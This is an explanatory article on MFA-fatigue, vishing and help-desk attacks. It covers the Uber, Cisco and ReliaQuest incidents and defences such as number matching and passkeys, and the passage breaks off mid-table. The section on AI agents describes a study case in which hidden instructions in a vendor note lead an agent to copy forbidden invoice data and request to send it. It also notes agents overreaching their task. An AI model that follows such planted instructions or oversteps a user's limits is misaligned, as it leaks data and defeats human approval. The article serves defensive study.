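# Approval Fatigue and Help-Desk Manipulation: Social Engineering Against the People Who Guard Security Systems and AI Agents

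## How approval prompts and account recovery work

Social engineering means getting access to a system by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking the technology. It works because many security systems leave a decision to a person when their own data cannot settle it. For example, an employee confirms a sign-in, a support worker resets a password, or a developer lets an AI system run a command. The software acts on the person's approval whether or not they considered it carefully.

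An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one action, and in ordinary work the right answer is nearly always yes. Employees start most of the sign-ins they confirm, and most people who call a support line about a lost password really have lost one. The rare request that should be refused arrives through the same channel and looks much like the rest.

### A sign-in with a password and a push prompt

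Passwords leak and people reuse them, so many organisations require a second proof at sign-in, which is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). A common second proof is the push prompt, an approval prompt that appears on the employee's phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the sequence. After the user enters a username and password, the identity platform, which checks the organisation's logins, sends a signal to an app on the user's phone. The app displays a notification, and the user opens it and accepts to complete the login.

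The simplest approval prompt shows the employee little more than that someone wants to sign in. It looks the same whether someone typed the password at the employee's own desk or in another country. Some versions add the location and the name of the application. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, urged Microsoft's customers to turn these details on, because a user can answer a simple prompt without knowing anything about the session behind it. He cited Microsoft's own studies, in which about 1% of users accepted a simple request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with working passwords for a thousand employees could expect about ten approvals from sending each of them a single prompt.

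Employees can judge a prompt by whether they have just tried to sign in. If they haven't, they should refuse it. The platform sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password, so an unexpected one is evidence that someone else has it. For this reason, CISA advises organisations to investigate the prompts that users refuse. Approving one by mistake gives a stranger a working session in the employee's name. Stronger designs include number matching, where the user must type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone, and phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site.

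An ordinary second factor is still worth using. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, a Microsoft study of its commercial accounts, found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% across the whole population it covered. A stolen password alone no longer gets an attacker in, so the person holding the phone becomes the next target.

### Single sign-on

The value of a stolen session depends on what the login gives access to, which in many organisations is nearly everything the employee uses. With single sign-on, the employee signs in once to the identity platform. When she then opens her email, the payroll system or the shared files, each application confirms with the platform that she has already signed in and lets her in without asking for another password.

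This arrangement leaves employees with fewer passwords to remember or reuse, and administrators can close a departing employee's access in one place. It also means fewer prompts, which matters a good deal once people start to tire of them.

But the applications rely on the platform's confirmation and don't check again who is at the keyboard. If the central login mistakenly lets an attacker in, the attacker can open every application that the employee could, for as long as the session lasts. The damage depends on the account. A warehouse worker's login may open a rota and a mailbox, while an administrator's may open the tools that control other people's accounts. An organisation can limit the damage by requiring another proof of identity for the most sensitive systems, but employees will then face more prompts.

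### A help-desk reset

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every login system needs a way to let users back in when they cannot pass its normal checks. This is called account recovery. In a large organisation, in-house or contracted help-desk staff handle much of this work for employees.

In a typical case, someone calls the help desk, gives a name, and explains the problem, perhaps a new phone that does not receive the prompts. The help-desk worker opens the employee's record and asks for some evidence of identity. If satisfied with the answers, the worker sets a temporary password, removes the old phone from the account, or does both. The caller then signs in and registers a new phone, which receives the push prompts from then on.

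The help-desk worker sees a record on a screen and hears a voice, but cannot see who is speaking. An employee number or a manager's name shows only that the caller knows it, and many other people may know it too. Even a diligent worker has to rely on other evidence, often weaker, because the caller says she has lost her usual proof of identity.

A mistaken approval at the help desk can therefore give an attacker more than a mistaken approval on a phone. An employee who approves an attacker's push prompt lets in someone who already had the password. A help-desk worker who resets both the password and the second factor gives the whole login to someone who may have started with only a name. Strong sign-in therefore offers little protection if a caller can get it reset by phone, and the real employee may not find out until her own sign-in fails.

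### An AI agent that pauses before a command

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits a few, and then proposes a command that deletes old build files. The software around the agent holds the command and shows it to the developer, who can allow or refuse it. If she allows it, the command runs on her machine, often with her own access rights. The agent then receives the result and continues to the next step, which may well require another approval.

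She sees the text of the command and perhaps a line of explanation. She does not see the contents of a script that the command starts, or whether the folder holds anything besides old build files. Sometimes the information she lacks comes from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

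The developer has to judge the content of each action because the employee's test for a push prompt doesn't work here. She did start this task, so every prompt belongs to something she asked for. Even without an attacker, an agent may misread the task and propose something that goes beyond it, which is called overreach. Approving a bad request can delete files, disclose private data or change a live system, and she cannot undo some of these effects.

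The volume of prompts makes the problem worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can properly review them, while each decision requires expert judgement and a memory of what the agent has done so far. They describe users who stop looking closely and approve prompt after prompt just to keep the agent working. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts is called approval fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's research to argue that the problem exists, but it does not measure its size.

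### Four reasons for a wrong yes

People approve things they should refuse for at least four reasons: they have too little information, they believe a false story from someone who seems entitled to ask, they want to finish their work, or they have seen so many similar requests that they no longer look at them (habituation). One incident can involve all four, but distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

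Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe because they broke limits the user had set. One group saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, and approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the pending action and approved 43.3%. A third group saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same information as the third, arranged to show the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, and approved 24.2%.

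Reading the extra evidence took time. The median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33.2 seconds with the final design, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The difference between the last two designs is uncertain because the range of plausible values includes zero, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Half of the requests in the study were bad, a far higher share than in normal work, so the percentages should not be generalized to real workplaces. The results still show that many people approved requests with the short prompt because it left out information they needed. Even with all the facts on the screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

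Showing people more facts on a screen does little against a convincing caller. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four people phoned 48 employees and falsely told them that their computers were sending out spam and that software from a website would fix it. Of the employees who had received no warning, 46.15% followed the callers' instructions. They may well have been paying close attention, but they believed the caller's story, which made installing the software seem sensible.

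Teaching people to spot fraud helps somewhat. In *Experimental Social Engineering*, Bullée's doctoral research, 59% of people without prior information gave away their keys, compared with 37% of those who had been taught, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). The benefit shrank as more time passed between the lesson and the attempt. Since many people gave up their keys even after the lesson, training looks inadequate on its own.

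An approval prompt almost always interrupts another task, and people are worse at handling two tasks at once than they think. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, used brain scans to study how people respond when a security message interrupts them. Activity fell in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in remembering facts, and the size of the fall predicted whether people disregarded the message. When the message came immediately after the other task, activity was comparable to when people dealt with the message alone. BYU Marriott's summary of the research, *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, reports that 87% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code.

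Prompts to approve a sign-in or an agent's command are harder to postpone until a quiet moment than software-update reminders, because work stops until someone answers and the quickest way to resume it is to press yes.

### Habituation and the studies of security warnings

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal as it keeps recurring without consequence. Most of what researchers know about it in computer security comes from studying warnings, such as the full-page notice a browser shows before opening a suspicious website. Like an approval prompt, a warning lets the person stop or continue.

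The largest of these studies, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), counted how people responded to 25,405,944 browser warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using data that some Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share. In the standard versions of the browsers, users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9.1% in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome. Users therefore heeded most of these warnings, whereas earlier laboratory work had suggested that people ignore almost all of them.

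Users clicked through the third type of warning much more often, 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Browsers show this warning when a website's certificate, a kind of digital identity document, fails a check. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, but a certificate check can fail because of an attack or because someone set up a server badly, and the browser usually cannot tell which. Some clicks through certificate warnings were therefore reasonable, and Akhawe and Felt could not separate them from the dangerous ones.

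Part of the gap between the browsers may come from counting repeated warnings. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If a user turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times, Firefox shows her two warnings and she clicks through one, a rate of 50%. Chrome shows her ten and she clicks through nine, a rate of 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome's users may also have learned from the repetition that the warning meant little.

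Comparing warnings within Chrome gives better evidence of habituation. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, which made up 56.0% of the warnings, and 57.4% of those for expired certificates, which made up 17.6%. They also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they did not measure attention directly, and expired certificates may surprise people more. Requiring extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Of the Firefox users who took the first two steps to bypass a certificate warning, 84% also took the third.

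People seem to know that too many messages wear them out. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) studied messages that tell users about a login without asking them to approve it. More than 95% of participants expected services to send these messages, but over 90% did not want one at every login.

To see habituation develop, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) did this twice in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first showed 15 people pictures of warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. With repetition, the brain's response weakened and the eyes came to rest in fewer places. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss. The researchers propose that the brain builds a model of a warning at the first viewing, automatically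 compares later warnings with it, and responds less when they match. None of this is deliberate, which suggests that telling people to concentrate harder will not help much.

The second experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students picked apps from an online store, installed three a day on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as the right to delete their photos, and they had passed a quiz on the list. They saw fewer than five of these permission warnings a day on average. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end.

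Declining attention to the warnings probably explains at least part of the drop. Vance and colleagues had split the students into two groups. One always saw a warning with the same look, and its rejection rate fell from 87% to 55%. The other saw a warning whose look kept changing, with new colours or animations, and its rate fell only to 76%. Impatience might explain some of the drop, because rejecting an app meant finding another, but both groups had the same chore to finish, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to anything but attention. Forgetting the rules does not explain the drop very well, since the students still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying in a survey afterwards.

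Neither the browser study nor the work by Vance and colleagues tested AI agents. The students were checking for four items that never changed, and a browser user sees one of a few standard pages. A developer supervising an agent sees a different command each time, in a prompt that otherwise looks the same. The new text might hold her attention, as the changing colours did, or she might come to recognise the prompt and stop reading the command.

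## Uber, 2022: repeated sign-in prompts

In September 2022 an intruder entered Uber's internal systems using a contractor's stolen password and one approved push prompt. The main account of the break-in is Uber's *Security update* (2022), which the company posted on 15 September and extended on 16 and 19 September, before its investigation had finished.

### What Uber confirmed and what the intruder claimed

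Uber thinks it likely that malware on the contractor's personal device exposed the password, and that the intruder then bought it on the dark web. The intruder repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval prompt, which blocked the login at first. Eventually the contractor accepted one, and the login succeeded.

Uber wrote that the sign-in attempts were repeated, but does not say how many prompts the contractor received, over what period, or why the contractor finally accepted one. Later retellings are more vivid. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022), for example, calls the break-in an MFA fatigue attack and describes a contractor flooded with requests.

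The intruder's account conflicts with Uber's explanation of where the password came from. According to HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, he said that he had texted an Uber employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. Uber's statement doesn't mention a message from a false IT worker, but it doesn't rule one out. Such a message could also explain why the contractor accepted a prompt. Tenable's *Five Lessons Every Cybersecurity Team Can Learn from the Uber Incident* treats the accepted prompt as confirmed and the method of obtaining it as uncertain, which seems right. Neither party was neutral, since the intruder may have wanted credit for a clever deception and Uber may have preferred not to mention one.

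The case is therefore weaker evidence of approval fatigue than its reputation suggests. The contractor approved the sign-in after repeated prompts, but may have been worn down, may have pressed the wrong button, or may have believed somebody's explanation.

### What the intruder reached

The intruder used the contractor's account to get into several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions on tools including G-Suite (email and documents) and Slack (messaging). He posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees an image.

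Uber also said he appeared to have downloaded some internal Slack messages and had accessed or downloaded information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. He could open Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws. A list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to another attacker, but Uber said it had fixed every flaw in the reports he could have seen.

The intruder's screenshots suggested wider access. KPMG lists Uber's cloud accounts, its incident-response portal and OneLogin, a single sign-on service, and attributes this access to administrator passwords stored in scripts on a shared internal drive. Uber does not mention the scripts in its statement. If KPMG is right, those passwords would help explain how one contractor's approval let the intruder into so many systems.

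Four days after first disclosing the incident, Uber said it had found no sign that the intruder reached the systems that run its apps, any user accounts, or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories. It had also found no changes to its code. These findings were interim and came from Uber itself.

Most of the damage Uber described was extra work for its staff, who shut down many internal tools, replaced the digital keys to many services, froze changes to the code, and made employees sign in again as the tools came back. The ride and delivery services kept running, with a small effect on customer support. Uber did not give a dollar figure for the damage.

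### Cisco: prompts and phone calls

Cisco, the network equipment maker, had discovered a similar break-in on 24 May 2022. Its threat-research group, Cisco Talos (2022), published a report with more detail about the approval. An employee had saved a Cisco password in a web browser, which copied it to the employee's personal Google account. The intruder took over that account, found the password, and then needed someone to approve a push prompt.

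The intruder sent many prompts and also arranged phone calls. The employee reported calls over several days from people who spoke English with various accents and claimed to work for support organisations the employee trusted. The callers tried to convince the employee to accept a prompt, and the employee eventually did. This gave the intruder access to the VPN, which staff use to reach Cisco's network from outside.

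Cisco Talos notes that people facing a flood of prompts may accept one by accident or simply to silence the phone. It does not say what the Cisco employee was thinking, or whether a caller was on the line when the employee accepted the prompt. However, its summary attributes the attack's success mainly to the calls, and the callers kept trying for days, so they presumably didn't expect the prompts to work alone. A false explanation probably played a large part at Cisco, while the only evidence of one at Uber is the intruder's own account.

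The two methods can also strengthen each other. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, described attacks in which dozens of password-reset prompts made people's Apple devices unusable until they had answered each one. A caller posing as Apple support then told the victim that the account was under attack and asked for a one-time code. The prompts served mainly to make the call believable, because the victim had just seen evidence that the account really was under attack. Someone who had refused every prompt could still lose the account by reading out the code.

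At Cisco, one approval from an employee gave the intruder lasting access, because the intruder then registered new devices that could answer later prompts without the employee. Fraudulent device registrations rose 178% from 2024 to 2025, according to Cisco Talos data reported in Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*.

Cisco's security team noticed the intruder after he had gained administrator rights and logged in to multiple systems. The team removed him and blocked his attempts to return over the following weeks. He had taken data used to check employees' logins and the contents of one employee's online folder, which Cisco said were not sensitive. Cisco reset every password in the company. It found no evidence that he had reached critical systems such as those for product development.

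Cisco Talos advised employers to teach staff how real support workers will contact them, what to do about an unexpected prompt, and whom to ask if they can't tell whether it is an attack or a technical fault. Having someone to ask gives an employee an alternative to trusting the caller. Cisco Talos also recommended stricter control over which devices can join an account, which would have made the single approval less useful to the attacker.

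### The arithmetic of repetition

Even without a phone call, repeated prompts give an intruder repeated chances. Suppose that an employee approves each false prompt with probability *p*, and that earlier prompts have no effect on later ones. She fails to approve a given prompt with probability 1 − *p*, and fails to approve all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that she approves at least one is therefore

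1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Even a user who is right 99 times out of 100 is a poor barrier if an intruder can keep sending prompts. Weinert's first-try acceptance rate of about 1%, from September 2022, gives a starting value for *p*. At that rate, the chance of at least one approval in 50 prompts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. It reaches 50% at 69 prompts.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but there are good reasons to think that later prompts may be either more or less dangerous than the first. They may be more dangerous because the employee grows tired of them, wants her phone back, or receives a call that explains them. She may also mistake a repeated prompt for a technical fault. *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of Cisco's sign-in product Duo, found that push notification timeouts were the largest category of Duo-related failures, so people who use such systems have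 seen legitimate prompts fail and return.

On the other hand, someone who has refused one prompt may have understood what is happening, and is then likely to refuse the next. People also differ, so an average approval rate of 1% could mean that everyone carelessly approves one prompt in a hundred, or that a few people do so often and the rest never do. In the second case, sending more prompts to a careful person doesn't help the attacker.

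The table shows three invented cases, each with a 1% chance that the first prompt is approved. In the first, the chance of approval is the same for every prompt. In the second, one person in ten has a 10% chance of approving each prompt, and everyone else always refuses. In the third, the chance of approval rises to 3% after the tenth prompt.

| Prompts sent to one person | Same 1% risk each time | A careless tenth of the workforce | Risk rises to 3% after ten prompts |
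|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 73.3% |

The three cases stay close together for the first five prompts and then diverge widely. A first-try rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of a few prompts but a poor guide to the effect of fifty. The 39.5% figure illustrates how small risks accumulate and is not a measured success rate for a fifty-prompt attack.

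### Measured acceptance rates

The largest set of real cases comes from Duo. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analysed 15,000 push-based attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and found that users accepted 5% of them. Most of those users had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

The 5% is close to the 4.9% that the formula gives for five prompts at 1% each. The match proves little, because Cisco Talos does not report how many prompts the other 95% of attacks involved. If most attacks stopped after a few prompts, most approvals would come early even if the chance of approval rose with every prompt. Long bombardments do account for few of the successes in the data, so it is unusual for a victim to give in at the fortieth prompt.

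Timing may matter more than persistence. In the data, attacks on users in the United States have a large peak between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are signing in for the day. An employee who has just typed her own password expects a prompt and may approve the intruder's by mistake, even if she is not tired. Because she really has just tried to sign in, asking herself whether she did would not help her catch the mistake.

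Most prompts within one attack came less than 60 seconds apart. Requests expired after 60 seconds, and the most common reason for failure was that nobody responded. Cisco Talos infers that attackers send a few prompts to one person and then move on to the next. Under the simple formula, one prompt to each of 50 people gives the same 39.5% chance of at least one approval as 50 prompts to one person, provided that the attacker has working passwords for all 50. Spreading the prompts out also avoids wasting them on someone who always refuses.

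### How common the attacks are

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching* reports Microsoft's figures of almost 41,000 sessions with multiple failed MFA attempts in August 2022, and 382,000 attacks over that year, or roughly 1,000 a day. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2023) gives about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day by the end of June 2023. The two daily figures don't establish a sixfold rise, because they may follow different counting rules, and repeated prompts to one person could count as one attack or as many attempts.

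By either count, these attacks are much rarer than plain password guessing. The same Microsoft report gives an average of 4,000 password attacks a second, or about 58,000 for every MFA fatigue attempt. The pattern was similar in 2025, when Microsoft's researchers attributed more than 97% of identity attacks to passwords, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*.

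But most password attacks never find a working password, and an attacker who can trigger a push prompt usually has one already, so prompts make up a larger share of successful or serious incidents. In the first quarter of 2024, a user's acceptance of a fraudulent prompt was the underlying cause in 25% of the cases that Cisco Talos' incident responders handled. These organisations had called for help, so the figure doesn't measure how likely any one attack is to succeed. According to DomainTools' summary of Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, 14% of social-engineering incidents involved repeated prompts, compared with 57% for phishing.

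### Limits on prompts and alerts on refusals

An organisation can lower the risk by reducing *p*, the chance that a user approves a given prompt, or *n*, the number of prompts. One way to reduce *p* is number matching, which Microsoft scheduled for all users of its Authenticator app in May 2023. The simplest way to reduce *n* is a cap. According to Dark Reading, administrators of Microsoft's system can limit the number of requests per user and lock the account or alert the security team when someone exceeds the limit. If each prompt carries a constant 1% risk of approval, stopping after five prompts instead of fifty cuts the chance of an approval from 39.5% to 4.9%.

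The cap helps only while it lasts. If the count resets every hour, an intruder with a working password can come back, and *n* keeps growing through the day. tenfold's *MFA Fatigue* suggests increasingly long waits between prompts, which slow this growth. The same article warns that a strict limit gives attackers a way to block real users from logging in. An employee locked out this way then has to ask the help desk to restore her access.

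Alerts bring in the security team, but many come too late. Splunk's ready-made detection rule *Azure AD Multiple Denied MFA Requests For User* raises an alert when a user refuses more than nine prompts within ten minutes. By the tenth prompt, the constant-risk formula gives a 9.6% chance of an approval, and most of the approvals in Duo's data came within the first five prompts. A rule that counts only refusals also misses ignored prompts, which were the most common kind of failure. Splunk's *Azure AD Multiple Failed MFA Requests For User* instead raises an alert after more than ten failed attempts within ten minutes.

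Lower thresholds would catch more attacks but also more accidents. Splunk warns that several refusals in a short time may come from authentication errors, and a security team that receives too many false alarms gets used to them, too. An organisation can reduce false alarms by sending users fewer prompts. Participants in *DuoLungo* often complained about repeated daily prompts, and the study suggests skipping them for 8 to 24 hours when the browser, device and network stay the same. It also suggests retrying failed notifications through several channels, which would help people whose prompts don't arrive but might also teach them that a second or third prompt is normal.

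An alert is most useful when it leads to a new password, since the intruder can trigger prompts only while the old one works. Weinert described how Microsoft's system raises a user's risk level after a single unapproved sign-in attempt that looks risky, perhaps because it comes from an unfamiliar place. The organisation can set the system to require a password change at that point. Redmondmag's *Azure Active Directory Gets 'Converged' Management for Authentication Methods* (2023) describes a feature, then in preview, that also marks a user as high-risk when she reports a suspicious prompt, so that administrators can limit access to the account or let her choose a new password. This depends on her reporting the prompt instead of dismissing it.

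These per-person measures do little against an intruder who sends one or two prompts to each of many employees. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* recommends combining lockouts with conditional access, which uses rules that check details such as the device or location before allowing a sign-in. If a rule rejects the attempt outright, the employee has no prompt to approve.

Microsoft has partly done this. In a post that November, Microsoft (2023) announced that its Authenticator app no longer showed a pop-up for sign-in requests that looked anomalous. The sign-in screen instead tells the user to open the app, where the request is waiting. An employee signing in from an unfamiliar hotel can still get in by taking this extra step, but an employee who has not tried to sign in has no reason to open the app. Microsoft said that it had held back more than 6 million notifications since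 the rollout began, and that attackers had triggered the vast majority of them. It made the change partly because an unexpected prompt can serve as a "hook" for a deceptive message or call. Without the pop-up, a caller has to invent a problem that the employee has not seen, but can still ask the employee to open the app.

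## ReliaQuest, 2026: a phone call and one approved prompt

On Saturday 22 August 2026, callers posing as security staff persuaded an employee of ReliaQuest to approve a sign-in. ReliaQuest is an American company that watches other organisations' networks for intruders, and five days earlier it had publicly warned about the group that later claimed the attack. The company mentions only one prompt, so the employee seems to have approved it because of the callers' story, not because of repeated prompts as at Uber.

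### The company's account

ReliaQuest (2026) reported within days that the attackers had registered a web address resembling its own and put up a copy of its single sign-on page. They then phoned several employees, each time giving the name of a security employee, and tried to steer them to the page. The name belonged to a real member of the security team, according to Techzine's *ShinyHunters strikes at security firm ReliaQuest*, which relays reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. One employee entered a password and approved the push prompt that followed.

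That prompt was probably genuine. The news site TechNadu describes an advisory from Okta, which supplies ReliaQuest's sign-in dashboard, about similar attacks. In those attacks, the intruder enters the stolen password into the real sign-in service, which sends a real prompt, and the fake page changes to match it. The employee has just tried to sign in, so checking whether she expected the prompt doesn't help her.

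The approval gave the attackers a brief session on the identity dashboard, the page where employees open their applications. ReliaQuest says they could only view it. They kept trying to open applications, but every attempt failed. Staff then ended the attackers' sessions, expired the password and reset every authentication factor.

The company says it looked for suspicious activity over 48 hours and found that the attackers had reached no other accounts, no business applications and no customer data, and had left themselves no way back in. It does not say how long the session lasted, or whether an alarm or the employee's report revealed it.

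### The attackers' claim and the outside evidence

ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, listed ReliaQuest on its leak site on 23 August. The listing included a taunt and three screenshots of an Okta account that included the employee's name, according to Cyber Daily's *ReliaQuest says no data accessed after failed ShinyHunters social engineering attempt* (2026). Dutch police have since arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of helping the group (Krebs on Security, 2026).

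An account linked to the group also replied on X to ReliaQuest's warning of 17 August, posting screenshots and asking "Who's hunting who?" *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (Markovic, 2026) places this exchange several days before the break-in. But if the screenshots came from the session on 22 August, the reply must have been posted that day or later. Both posts have disappeared from X, so the order is hard to check.

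The attackers apparently told BleepingComputer that they had only limited access to one employee's account, a statement relayed by Techzine and Xakep's *Группировка ShinyHunters атаковала ИБ-компанию ReliaQuest* (2026). However, Markovic reports that the group claimed deeper access than the company admitted, and a leak-site listing normally implies stolen data. Cyber Daily also attributes a quotation to the group, but it exactly matches a sentence in ReliaQuest's post. That may be an editing error, or the group may have endorsed the company's wording. Techzine, Xakep and Cyber Daily all draw on BleepingComputer, so their reports count as one piece of evidence.

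Outsiders have confirmed very little. When the security company SOCRadar published *ShinyHunters Claims ReliaQuest Breach* (2026), it had identified no validated samples of stolen data and no ransom demand. It listed as an open question whether any regulator, police force, insurer or independent investigator had corroborated ReliaQuest's account. In *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident* (2026), Muncaster writes that SOCRadar's analysis backs the company, but the passage he quotes says only that the posts on X don't prove a breach. Health-ISAC's *Cyber Incidents TLP WHITE* (2026), a notice to health-care organisations, repeats the company's main findings and gives no sign of a separate investigation.

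ReliaQuest admitted that a caller had fooled one of its staff, and the extortion group admitted that it had got almost nothing. Both admissions are embarrassing, which makes them the best evidence here. It therefore looks well established that the attackers briefly viewed one dashboard, and likely that they had no wider access. ReliaQuest is the only source for why they got no further.

### Why a trusted device mattered

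ReliaQuest credits a rule that only its own devices can open its applications. Companies usually enforce such a rule by storing a cryptographic key or certificate on each laptop they manage. When someone tries to open an application, the sign-in system requires proof that their device holds one. The attackers had a valid password and approval but were using their own machine.

A caller can't easily get around this protection by persuading an employee. The employee can read a code aloud or press a button on request, but she has never seen the key in her laptop and has no ordinary way to pass it on. The rule also limits what an attacker can do with her approval. ReliaQuest wrote that it does not treat a sign-in as "permission to do anything at all".

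Other organisations have lost more after similar calls. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* describes voice phishing ("vishing") calls in January 2026. The callers posed as IT staff, said that the company was updating its MFA settings, and collected passwords and codes through fake pages. They then copied data from the cloud applications that the stolen session let them reach. The contrast suggests that ReliaQuest's device rule helped, although the victims may also have differed in how fast they noticed the intruders.

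ReliaQuest's rule still let the attackers see the dashboard, and its list of the company's applications could make the next call more convincing. An organisation can also require a trusted device at the central login, which would stop the attackers from seeing the dashboard. Employees with a new or broken laptop would then be locked out more often and have to ask the help desk for an exception.

Another limit of the check is that it identifies the machine but not who is controlling it. This matters for some of the cases Cisco Talos handled later in 2026.

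### Number matching, step by step

ReliaQuest does not say whether its employee had to enter a number to approve the prompt. Number matching changes the ordinary push prompt as follows:

1. Someone enters a username and password on the sign-in page.
2. The identity platform generates a number for that attempt, displays it on the sign-in page, and sends a request to the employee's phone.
3. The app on the phone asks the employee to type in the number.
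4. The platform compares the two numbers and completes the login only if they match.

Number matching keeps an employee from blindly approving a sign-in because she must enter a number that isn't on her phone. If an intruder starts the sign-in elsewhere, the number appears on his screen, so she can't approve the request just to stop the notifications. CISA adds that each request has its own number, so sending more requests gains the intruder little.

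This could greatly reduce the risk from repeated prompts. Suppose the 1% of users who would accept a plain prompt instead guess a two-digit number at random. The chance that a single false prompt succeeds falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Under the constant-risk formula, the chance of at least one success in 50 prompts falls from 39.5% to about 0.5%.

Number matching also helps an employee who is signing in when an intruder's request arrives. If she mistakes the intruder's request for her own, she types the number from her own screen, which almost certainly doesn't match his, and his login fails.

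A live call gives the intruder a way to get the number to the employee. The caller can tell her the number, or the fake page can display it. To her, the step looks like an extra security measure, so she may trust the call more. A correct number shows only that the person holding the phone has received information from the sign-in screen, which may be someone else's. At ReliaQuest, the employee was already following a caller's instructions on a fake page, so number matching would probably not have prevented the approval.

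### How phishing-resistant sign-in works

The employee needed a way to tell the real sign-in page from the copy. With phishing-resistant sign-in, software makes that check. The most common form uses two related standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn, which major browsers, operating systems and phones support. The key used to sign in can be stored in a small physical token or in the laptop or phone itself, and consumer products often call it a passkey.

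When the employee registers, her device creates a pair of keys for that one site. The private key can produce digital signatures, and the public key can only check them. The site stores the public key, and the device stores the private key with the site's address.

At each later sign-in, the site sends a fresh random value called a challenge. The browser passes it to the device along with the address of the open page. The device looks for a key registered to that address. If it finds one, it asks the employee for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, then signs data that include the challenge and the address. The site checks the signature and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

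On a lookalike page, the browser passes the lookalike address to the device, which has no key for it, so the sign-in stops. Copying the real site's challenge onto the fake page doesn't help the attacker, because the address is still wrong. Reusing a recorded signature also fails, because it contains an old challenge. The employee may believe everything the caller says, but she has no code to read out and no remote request to approve. Her PIN only unlocks the key on her own device, so it is of little use to someone on the phone.

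This protection covers sign-in, and attackers can get around it in several ways. If the organisation keeps push prompts or text messages as a backup, an attacker can choose the weaker method. A help-desk reset can also undo the protection.

A caller can also misuse a legitimate sign-in method on the genuine site. Many services let a user connect a device without a proper keyboard, such as a television, by entering a short code on another device. If the code belongs to the attacker's device, an employee who enters it on the genuine page grants him access, even though her key works as designed. Organisations can turn off this kind of sign-in for staff who don't need it.

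Criminals have already used such codes. *Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft's researchers had tracked since May 2026. The callers pose as internal IT staff and say that a passkey or another sign-in setting needs an immediate update. They often use this story to lead employees to a fake sign-in page or a device-code request rather than to set up a passkey. Callers can therefore use an employer's move away from weaker sign-in methods as their excuse.

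### CISA's ranking and the pace of change

CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks the common second proofs from strongest to weakest and lists the threats to each.

| Method, strongest first | Fake login pages | Repeated prompts | Attacks on the phone number or network |
|---|---|---|---|
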